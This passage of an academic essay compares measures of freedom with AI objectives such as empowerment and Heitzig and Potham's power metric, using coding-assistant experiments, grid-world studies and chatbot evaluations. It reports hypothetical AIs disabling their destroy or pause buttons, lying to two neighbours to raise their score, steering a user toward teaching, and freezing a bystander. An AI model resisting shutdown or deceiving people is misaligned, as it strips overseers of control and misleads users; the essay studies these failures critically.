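Even with a corrected formula, physical change would not always be a good guide to variety. Garnett compares a restaurant that offers fifty different wines with one that offers fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. Ordering has much the same physical effects in both, but the first list is far more varied. Voting is an even clearer example, because choosing a different candidate may move the pencil only a few centimetres, but voters care about that difference much more than about being able to walk a longer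 route to the polling station.

Sugden also asks why we should measure change as a physicist would rather than as a biologist or an artist would. Carter replies that Sugden may have confused the content of a definition with the reasons for adopting it. A definition of freedom can be value-free, in that it contains no ethical terms, even if we adopted it for ethical reasons. Carter thinks a measure of freedom as such must be value-free in this sense, but that our justification for it can appeal to ethics. He accepts that his own measure may need revising, for instance if it conflicts too often with common sense.

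In a 2004 article, Carter also argues that we should distinguish freedom from freedom of choice, which he says may help settle disputes about whether similar options matter. Someone could then say that both restaurants make their customers equally free, but that the one with fifty different wines gives them a better choice. The example then no longer counts against Carter's measure, but the measure becomes less useful here, because the amount of freedom no longer explains why anyone would prefer the more varied list.

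## What does an AI that maximizes reachable outcomes compute?

Philosophers and economists wanted to measure freedom to compare people's situations. Some AI researchers want a similar number for a machine to try to increase. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the best-known measure of this kind, though they designed it for artificial creatures, not for helping people. They wanted one general goal to replace the separate goals designers write for each task. Sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they noticed that all three give their owner more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available.

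Counting actions would be too crude, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. They treated a person's action as a message sent into the world and the resulting state as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the result can carry about the action:

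empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is our uncertainty about that state before we know the action, and H(S′ | A) is our remaining uncertainty once we know the action. The difference, I, is called mutual information. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

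Suppose Ruth is at a drinks machine with four buttons, for tea, coffee, soup and juice. If she is equally likely to press each of them, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about her drink, and none once we know which button she pressed. Her empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose the juice button also gives soup. If she still pressed all four equally often, soup would come half the time and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. The mutual information is highest when the three drinks are equally likely, so her empowerment is log2 3, about 1.58 bits. If the machine gave a random drink whatever she pressed, her empowerment would be 0.

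Unreliable buttons also lower the score. A machine with two buttons scores 1 bit if both always work, but only 0.53 bits if each gives the other button's drink 10% of the time. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment depends only on the number of different results, so it ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule would.

Ruth does not have to press the buttons equally often. If she has coffee every morning, her empowerment is still 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that an empowerment-driven agent does not choose its own actions using the probabilities that give the maximum. Some later researchers drop the maximum and calculate the mutual information from how people are likely to act. They call the result effective empowerment. Ruth would score 0 on that measure if she were certain to press coffee.

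### A goal that needs no guess about what people want

A more familiar way to build a helpful machine is to have it work out what a person wants and pursue that. But its guess may be wrong. Ellis and colleagues describe coding assistants that suggest a large block of code based on a mistaken assumption. The programmer accepts the code and then has to spend time fixing it. An assistant could ask what the programmer wants, but frequent questions are annoying. Heitzig and Potham add that people's goals change and cannot be determined from their behaviour alone.

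A machine that increases empowerment does not have to guess what a person wants. Suppose it has to book a restaurant for Ruth without knowing whether she will want fish or liver. It books a restaurant that serves both, because that gives her 1 bit of empowerment, while a restaurant that serves only one gives her 0 bits. The machine still needs to know what the restaurants serve and that Ruth will get what she orders.

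Researchers first used empowerment to make artificial agents explore their surroundings, and later to train agents to help someone else. The early assistants worked in simple grid worlds and video games. Ellis and colleagues wanted to apply the idea to language models and real programmers.

### Writing only what is predictable

It is hard to calculate how much each possible suggestion would affect everything a programmer might go on to write. Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut, a training method called Empower:

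1. They take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how likely each following token is, given the text so far. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket.
3. They multiply these probabilities together, and stop just before the product falls below a chosen threshold.
4. They train the assistant to write the text up to that point and no further.

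Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The running products are 98%, 95%, 90% and 54%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

An action cannot carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action. If anybody could have predicted what a programmer would type next, typing it has almost no effective empowerment. An assistant that types it for her gets her sooner to a decision that makes a difference. But uncertainty about an action is only an upper bound on its empowerment. The wording of a comment, for example, may be hard to predict and still have little effect on the rest of the program. The trained assistant has also only learned to continue while the text is obvious, and never works out which programs its user could write.

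Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a second language model playing the programmer. The assistant suggested some code, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to ten tokens, and they continued like this for up to 50 rounds. The test used 554 competitive programming problems. These are the results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with two different models as the programmer:

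| Assistant | Solved, Gemma as programmer | Suggestions accepted | Solved, Llama as programmer | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |

The Llama programmer accepted the untrained assistant's short suggestions much more often than Empower's, but solved far fewer problems with them. So Empower's advantage does not come simply from keeping suggestions short. The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. That seems too high for an average, because the improvement over the 20-token version ranged from 31% to 191% across the three assistant models and two simulated programmers.

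Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was a model without that training, limited to 20 tokens. Participants didn't know which was which. After a pilot study, the researchers had lowered Empower's threshold to about 6%, so this version wrote text that was much less predictable than the text in the simulations.

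| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most people clearly preferred Empower, and 17 of the 18 said they had to delete its work less often than the other assistant's. The reason is less clear. People rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants, so they may have liked Empower because its suggestions stopped at the right points, or just because it interrupted them less often and with shorter text. The figures also imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. The results don't show whether Empower helped people solve more problems.

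### Power as the ability to reach goals

Empowerment measures how much a person can influence what happens, whether or not anyone would want to influence it. Drawing on the capability approach, Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure of how well people can reach their goals. Their AI considers a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which one a person has, and uses a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal.

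A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they want. For each goal g, the AI calculates the person's goal-attainment capability, C, by working backwards:

- If the person has already reached g, C is 1.
- If everything is over and they have not reached it, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the average value C will have after the next step.

The discount γ is slightly less than 1, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and Ruth is certain to reach a goal in three steps, her C for that goal is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The calculation includes her likely mistakes, so if she would probably take the wrong road to the town, her C for reaching it is lower.

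The AI then combines all the goals into one number for the person's power:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

The sum is over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If Ruth can be sure of reaching any one of k goals and has no chance of reaching the others, each of the k goals adds 1 to the sum, because 1 to any power is 1. The sum is then k and her power is log2 k, so eight such goals give her 3 bits.

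Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from several conditions. The ranking of situations should not depend on how the goals are labeled, and if a goal has the same C in two situations, that shared value should not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions mean that the AI must add up some function of each goal's C. A goal that is out of reach should add nothing, so the function is 0 when C is 0. Delaying every goal by the same amount should not change which of two situations is better, so the function must be a power of C. The logarithm makes the values of unrelated choices add up. If Ruth can choose among four dinners and, separately, between two films, she has eight combinations, or 3 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the dinners and 1 bit for the films.

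ζ must be greater than 1 so that the measure favours reliability. For example, one person might choose between two certain prizes, and another between two coin tosses, each of which gives one of two further prizes. With ζ = 1, both score 1 bit, since log2 2 and log2 (4 × ½) are equal. With ζ = 2, the certain prizes still score 1 bit, but the uncertain ones score log2 (4 × ¼) = 0. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical in simple one-step cases. Someone who can choose any of four results has 2 bits, and someone who gets one of the four by a fair lottery has −2.

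*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a small test in which a robot in a grid world was trained with an early version of this objective. A locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

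The difference between the two measures matters when people misunderstand their situation. Suppose a waiter brings Ruth liver whenever she orders fish, and fish whenever she orders liver. Her order still determines her dinner, so her empowerment is 1 bit. But if she does not know about the switch, she will never get what she wants, and her C is 0 for both dishes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that high power of Heitzig and Potham's kind guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee such power. It also shows that an assistant maximizing empowerment may give someone a great deal of influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, rather than a simpler arrangement that would let them reach every goal. In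 simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### The best length for a menu

If each option leads with certainty to a different result, a longer menu always increases empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure instead favours a limited menu, because people make more mistakes when they have more options.

Suppose a menu has k options, each of which achieves a different goal. A person with a particular goal wants one option and has no use for the others. Heitzig and Potham assume that the right option has a weight of e^β and each wrong one a weight of 1, and that the person picks options in proportion to their weights. A higher β means a more rational chooser. The probability of picking the right option is then

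C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This is the same for all k goals, so the person's power is

I = log2 k + ζ log2 e^β − ζ log2 (e^β + k − 1)

The first term rises as the menu gets longer, and the last term pulls the total down. Power is greatest when one more option would add as much through the first as it takes away through the last, which happens when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Rearranging gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

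With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options for someone with β = 2 and about 19 for someone with β = 3.

| Options | Right choice, β = 2 | Power, β = 2 | Right choice, β = 3 | Power, β = 3 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 80% | 1.94 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 19 | 29% | 0.69 bits | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 bits | 34% | 2.21 bits | 5.32 bits |

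The best menus are still surprisingly long. With 19 options, the more rational chooser chooses correctly only 53% of the time, but the AI ranks this menu above one with six options, where she would choose correctly 80% of the time. A larger ζ puts more weight on reliability. With ζ = 3, the best menu for her has nine or ten options, and she chooses correctly about 70% of the time.

The model also assumes that every extra option is equally confusing. A menu of 40 dishes under clear headings might cause fewer mistakes than a badly organised list of ten. An AI with a good model of human behaviour could account for this, and would then have a reason to organise the menu as well as shorten it.

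### When the AI asks for confirmation

Mistakes also give the AI a reason to check an order before carrying it out. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI can act on the first order or ask for one or more confirmations. If any answer differs from the order, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and γ is 0.99.

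| Confirmations | C for the action the person wants | Chance that the AI eventually does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 10% |
| One | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| Two | 0.958 | 0.1% |

Asking for confirmation once is best, because it prevents most of the mistakes and asking a second time would prevent too few more to justify the delay. Their 2025 paper gave the answer as two, but the formula in the later paper supports one. If the person made mistakes only 1% of the time, the AI would do slightly better to obey immediately. An AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure doesn't account for human error.

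But the AI may not obey every order. Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most of the values they tried, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It may even disable the pause button if it expects people to use it too often. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

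### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a target square, and when they reach it a new target appears elsewhere. Walls and boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. It learns to help the user, and its training ignores the bystander's options.

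Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's effective empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's next move affects their position three steps later. They added this up over a run, giving later steps slightly less weight, and compared the total with the total from a run in which the assistant acted at random. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the assistant as having disempowered the bystander.

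They tried four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each. They trained one version of each kind to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
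| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, which makes the mid-range figures hard to interpret. An assistant that affected the bystander by chance would reduce their options in about half the layouts. The 96% figure is much too high to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues think the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, so it kept freezing the bystander. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

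In one of the worst layouts, an assistant that could not pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not help the user. The bystander was worse off there only compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident.

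Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets.

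A simple sum can still favour taking away someone's last choice. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and the assistant can raise the user to 3 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The total rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently, with the formula

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with little power. With ξ = 1, P is 0 before the change, because ½ + ½ = 1. Afterwards the sum is ⅛ + 1, so P falls to about −0.17. However much the user gained, the bystander's loss alone would keep the sum above 1, so an AI using this formula would always count the change as a loss.

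## Which values of choice does such an AI capture?

An AI that maximizes people's options compares situations by a single number. If two situations get the same number, the AI has no reason to prefer either. We can therefore test whether the objective captures a particular value of choice by looking for two situations that have the same score but differ in that value.

### When there is more to know about someone

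Suppose a town has two restaurants that each serve four dishes, with no dish on both menus. An AI has to book one of them for Ruth, who always gets what she orders. Each restaurant scores 2 bits on both the original empowerment measure and Heitzig and Potham's measure of power.

If the AI knows nothing about her tastes, this tie seems right, since each restaurant has a 50% chance of serving her favourite of the eight dishes. Now suppose her favourite has a 90% chance of being fish, and the other seven dishes are equally likely. The restaurant with fish has a 94% chance of serving her favourite and the other has a 6% chance, but both still score 2 bits. So the score tracks predictive value best when nobody knows what Ruth wants, and becomes a worse guide as there is more to know about her tastes.

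Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the AI starts out knowing nothing about a person's goals, forms beliefs about them and gives more weight to the likelier ones. This would fix the booking. But once the AI is sure that Ruth wants fish, a restaurant that serves only fish scores at least as well as one with four dishes, and better if she sometimes orders the wrong thing. In that case the AI would book the fish restaurant and leave her no choice. An AI that gradually unlearned its beliefs would keep some weight on the other dishes, in case her tastes change.

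Their preference for reliability also makes the score differ from predictive value. Suppose a customer with β = 2 is equally likely to want any of 19 dishes. The AI prefers a menu of six to a menu of all 19, even though he gets the dish he wants only 19% of the time from the shorter menu, which usually doesn't include it, and 29% of the time from the full one.

An AI that knows nothing about Ruth in particular could still know a lot about people in general. But Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom makes her power depend only on how many goals she can reach and how reliably, whatever the goals are. Suppose the AI can get her either to the hospital before her father dies or to the cinema before the film starts. If each trip achieves one goal and leaves her later options unchanged, the two trips score the same, even though the hospital matters far more by Scanlon's normalized value.

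### The predictable gift

In Ellis and colleagues' method, an assistant takes over whatever is predictable. They expect it to help with other kinds of writing besides code, and with agents that infer when a person would predictably do something and do it automatically.

Suppose a man sends his wife flowers every anniversary. This year he has a 99% chance of choosing lilies, because she carried them at their wedding, and a 1% chance of choosing roses. This choice can carry at most 0.08 bits of effective empowerment, while his random pick between two nearly identical cards can carry a full bit. With the 80% threshold from the simulations, an assistant would send the lilies for him and let him choose the card.

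This gets the demonstrative value of the two choices backwards. The lilies are predictable because he remembers the wedding, while the card reflects almost nothing about him. How much he loses depends on how the assistant takes over. If he told it to send lilies every year, sending them still carries out his decision. If it noticed the pattern and ordered them itself, his wife would get lilies even in a year when he forgot the date.

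Predictability is a good reason for the AI to fill in a closing bracket in a program, but the method treats the husband's choice of lilies the same way. It does better when only people who know the couple could predict his choice. A general language model would probably stop before a private joke and leave it to the husband, but a model that had learned his habits might write the joke too.

Neither empowerment in its original form nor Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on what a person usually does. But suppose a machine sends lilies on a man's behalf unless he tells it otherwise. He can still send roses or nothing at all, so both measures give him the same score as when he orders the flowers himself.

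Some evidence suggests that people can lose something in this way while keeping all their options. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once and felt the words were not really theirs. They could have written something else, so an AI that counted their options would have found nothing wrong. Many other people accepted Claude's scripts without complaint, at least in the same conversation.

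### Who gets the short menu?

Suppose one doctor asks a patient which of two nearly identical antibiotics she wants, and another just writes a prescription. If the AI's model records only whether patients recover, both patients have 0 bits, although the second may feel slighted.

If the model distinguishes the drugs, the choice is worth 1 bit, but the score still doesn't count the insult. Suppose ten patients on a ward each have this choice and no other, and the hospital can save the same amount of money by no longer asking the oldest patient or by no longer asking anyone. With ξ = 1, the ward's total score P falls from −2.32 to −2.46 under the first policy and to −3.32 under the second, so the AI stops asking the oldest patient. She has 0 bits under either policy, but much more reason to feel insulted if she is the only one not asked.

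An AI with this objective might even create such insults, because it offers fewer options to people who seem to make more mistakes. It might offer one customer six dishes and a more rational customer at the next table 19. The first customer might never notice, but if he did, he could reasonably infer that he was offered fewer dishes because he seemed bad at choosing, and feel the kind of embarrassment Scanlon's diner wanted to avoid. The restaurant could prevent this by printing six recommended dishes on the front of everybody's menu and the rest on the back.

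Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow social norms that generally help people reach their goals. These would include queueing. The AI would have less reason to follow a norm of consulting patients who will recover either way, unless patients who feel slighted stop going to the doctor.

### Burnt fish and forty colours

Such an AI keeps options open even if nobody will use them, as someone who valued freedom for its own sake would. But it also gets credit for options that seem worthless. A menu of fish and liver and a menu of fish and burnt fish each give Ruth 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to some possible goal, so eating burnt fish can count as a goal, and neutrality gives it the same weight as any other.

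In Gustafsson's insurance example, {buy} and {free} each have an empowerment of 0 bits, {buy, skip} has 1 bit and {buy, skip, free} has 1.58 bits. Like simple counting, empowerment therefore avoids the contradiction by letting dominated options improve a choice. Hurka and Cote could accept this, but Sen could not. Heitzig and Potham's measure also lets dominated options count, and it violates harmlessness because a long enough menu lowers a person's power.

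Dominated options matter less if the AI looks further ahead. An employee who gains the right to take a pay cut has one more option today. A pay rise would let her buy more for years, so a far-sighted AI would probably prefer to get her the rise. Looking further ahead doesn't help with the burnt fish, because eating it leaves Ruth with much the same future as eating the good fish.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others can distort the score. Suppose the model distinguishes forty colours of car. Someone who can only travel by car, but in any colour, scores 5.3 bits, while someone who can take the train or a grey car scores 1. If the model ignores colour, the first person's score drops to 0 bits and the second's stays at 1.

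They suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals separately. But the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected a similar choice of goals, partly because it would not work well when someone refined the model.

### Who brings the result about?

Suppose Ruth wants fish, and a waiter brings her fish whatever she does. She has 0 bits on both measures, so a helper who just delivers the result she prefers gets no credit. Empowerment has an advantage here over measures that count every state that could come about, because it counts the difference that a person's own actions make. As Yang and colleagues point out, a state can remain accessible only because other people or outside forces produce it.

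A second waiter takes Ruth's order. A third watches her face as she reads the menu and brings whatever she seems to want, without asking. If both always bring the dish she wants, and the model counts her expression as an action, her score is 1 bit with either waiter. The score therefore measures effective power but not procedural control.

This result follows from one of the axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's measure, which they call consequentialism. Under this axiom, a person's capability to reach a goal may depend only on the probabilities of the possible trajectories, the sequences of states that may follow. A trajectory includes the states along the way as well as the final one, but how Ruth reaches a goal affects her score only if it changes how soon or how reliably she gets there, or if some other goal refers to it.

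An AI with this objective also promotes freedom where a Kantian would respect it. Suppose the AI must either let a gang lock up five people or lock up one innocent person to prevent this. With 1 bit for each person who is free, 0 for each who is not, and ξ = 1, P is −2.46 if the gang succeeds and −1.81 if the AI locks up the innocent person, so the AI locks that person up. The formula's protection for a person's last choice does not prevent this, because the other five would lose their last choices if the gang succeeded.

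Pettit's objection to depending on a ruler's goodwill also applies to people who can reach their goals only with an AI's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or start working against people. It would then have a reason to make sure they could manage without it. This deals with the risk of losing the help, but not with the dependence itself.

### An assistant that shapes what people want

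Suppose Ruth decides to teach after thinking about her five job offers for a month. Or suppose she decides to teach after an assistant has spent a year praising teachers to her and mentioning unhappy lawyers, because its developer wants more people to teach. All five offers stay open in both cases. If she can reliably take any of them, she has 2.32 bits either way, because the figure doesn't depend on where her goal came from. The second case is troubling because of how she came to have her reasons, as with Pereboom's Professor Plum.

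An AI that ignores people's actual goals has the advantage of gaining nothing by changing them. An AI that tries to satisfy people's goals has a reason to give them goals that are easy to satisfy. The advantage shrinks if the AI learns what people want and weights their goals accordingly, since it would then do better if Ruth came to want whatever was easiest to get. Effective empowerment creates an odder incentive. Ruth scores 0 at the drinks machine if she is certain to have coffee, so an assistant could raise her score by making her tastes less predictable.

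Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would make goals harder to reach. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to pay for half of a well, but only if the other pays too, and each correctly expects the other to refuse. The AI could tell each of them that the other has already agreed. Both would then pay and get water, and their scores would rise even though the AI had lied to them.

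Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's power overall. Someone who cares about sourcehood would probably object anyway. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the AI for any gap between its predictions of people's behaviour and what people believe about each other. This would discourage lies about the neighbours, but not the campaign in favour of teaching.

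### Can the missing values go into the description?

A defender of these measures could reply that the states are too crude. If "teaching by choice" and "teaching by posting" were different states, the AI could take the difference into account. Heitzig and Potham already do something like this with promises, treating two otherwise identical situations as different states if the AI has made different commitments in them.

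But a finer description is not enough by itself. Suppose the model records whether the doctor asked about the antibiotics. One patient is sure to end up "cured and asked", and the other "cured and not asked". If each of these is a goal, each patient can reach only one goal, so both still have 0 bits. Neutrality prevents the AI from treating either goal as better.

To get the right answer, a designer could count "cured" and "cured and asked" as goals and leave out "cured and not asked". The first patient can then reach two goals and has 1 bit, while the second can reach one and has 0. But the designer has decided that being asked has value and being ignored has none, and has made being asked worth as much as doubling the number of goals the patient can be sure of reaching. Nothing in the mathematics supports that figure.

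Some facts about process are easy to record, such as who pressed a button, but others take judgement. Whether a doctor's "Leave it to me" is kind or condescending depends on the tone, what the patient said before and what the doctor says to other patients. Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid such judgements by relying mostly on the structure of the world, meaning its possible states, the actions available and their likely consequences. They describe some parts of their model as significantly loaded with meaning, namely those about people's habits, their expectations of each other and the social norms behind these.

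This drawback may be acceptable, since language models already understand a good deal about social norms. But the measure would then depend on a model's judgement of what counts as an insult, and an AI trying to raise its score might exploit mistakes in that judgement. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham advise against maximizing their score too hard, because they think it will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power.

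### Judging options by what they are worth

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also build on the capability approach, but they judge options by their worth to the person. They define a person's freedom as the set of all ways of living open to them. Real freedom includes only those that keep the person above a minimum in basic capabilities, such as health, practical reason and relationships with others. Maximal life plans are the ways of living that no available alternative beats by the person's own considered values. Because a person's values, such as career and family, may not fit on a single scale, very different lives can all be maximal.

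They hold that an interaction with an AI is acceptable only if it leaves the person some real freedom and does not take away an unbeaten life without leaving one at least as good by the person's own values. An AI benefits someone meaningfully if it improves their basic capabilities or their life plans. Otherwise a new option is at best a weak benefit, like a voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from picking up a phone. On this approach, the option of burnt fish adds nothing that matters. The approach also explains why Ruth should see her father rather than the film.

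The approach does less to protect the process of choosing. Suppose the school's offer is better than Ruth's other four by all of her values. A labour office could then take the other four away without breaking either condition. London and Heidari could answer that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that Ruth may value making the decision herself. But then they too would have to include the process in the description of her life.

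They also explain when someone may override a person's choice for that person's own good. In an example they adapt, a woman is so absorbed in conversation that she boards a downtown train when she means to go uptown, and her friend pulls her off. This is justified if:

- the friend knows what she would choose by her own values;
- she is missing some relevant fact;
- there is no time to tell her;
- the harm of pulling her off does not outweigh the harm of taking the wrong train.

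An AI that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals could not meet the first condition. It could only ask her to confirm that she wanted this train.

Applying this approach requires knowing a great deal about people. Heitzig and Potham object that it needs a deep understanding of meaning and a list of basic capabilities that is hard to compile. They make a similar objection to a proposal by Ryan Lowe, Joe Edelman and colleagues, including Heitzig, to align AI with people's values instead of their goals or preferences. London and Heidari do not currently intend their model to be automated. They also treat a person's values as fixed, so the model does not cover an assistant that gradually persuades Ruth to value teaching.

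### Testing assistants directly

Researchers can also test how assistants behave without reducing that behaviour to one number. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours and had another model score the replies.

| Behaviour | What the request contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
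| Avoid value manipulation | An unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | One false claim among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

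The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some behaviours were changing quickly. Twelve older models scored below 10% on clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Models that do well on one behaviour can also do badly on another. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%) but lowest on respecting unusual values (25.1%). xAI's models scored 17.8% on the first and 52.0% on the second.

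Sturgeon and colleagues connect leaving decisions to users with sourcehood, because people may be less the source of what they do when an assistant decides for them. But the users in this test explicitly ask the assistant to decide, and give reasons such as stress. On Walker's account, refusing could be disrespectful, as it would be to ignore a patient who wants his daughter to choose his treatment. People also disagree about what supports agency. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, individual human judges' agreement with the mean score of the others averaged only 0.32, while the AI judge's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

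Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations, define disempowerment in a way that hardly depends on options. People are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions do not fit their values. A prisoner could be fully empowered in this sense, and having many options does not rule out disempowerment. The definition therefore covers the lies to the neighbours and the messages people disowned, but not the loss of Ruth's job offers.

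Serious problems were rare. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, for example where the assistant confirmed a delusion. It found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. People showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

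In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. This could mean that people like flattery, or that some of them really want to be told what to do. Either way, users' approval is a poor way to find the problems that counting options misses.

The pairs of cases give these results for AI objectives based on reachable outcomes:

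| Value | Cases compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A menu with Ruth's probable favourite, and one without it | Partly captured, and best when nobody knows what she wants |
| Demonstrative | Ordering the lilies, and letting a machine send them unless told otherwise | Partly captured: the options remain, but it makes no difference who acts |
| Symbolic | A doctor who asks about two similar drugs, and one who doesn't | Missed |
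| Intrinsic | Fish and liver, and fish and burnt fish | Partly captured, if worthless options should not count |
| Opportunity aspect | Reaching a dying father, and reaching the cinema | Partly captured: what people can achieve counts, but not how much it matters |
| Process aspect: effective power | Fish whatever Ruth does, and fish because she ordered it | Captured: the scores differ |
| Process aspect: procedural control | A waiter who takes her order, and one who reads her face | Missed |
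| Sourcehood | Deciding to teach, and being talked into it by an assistant | Missed |
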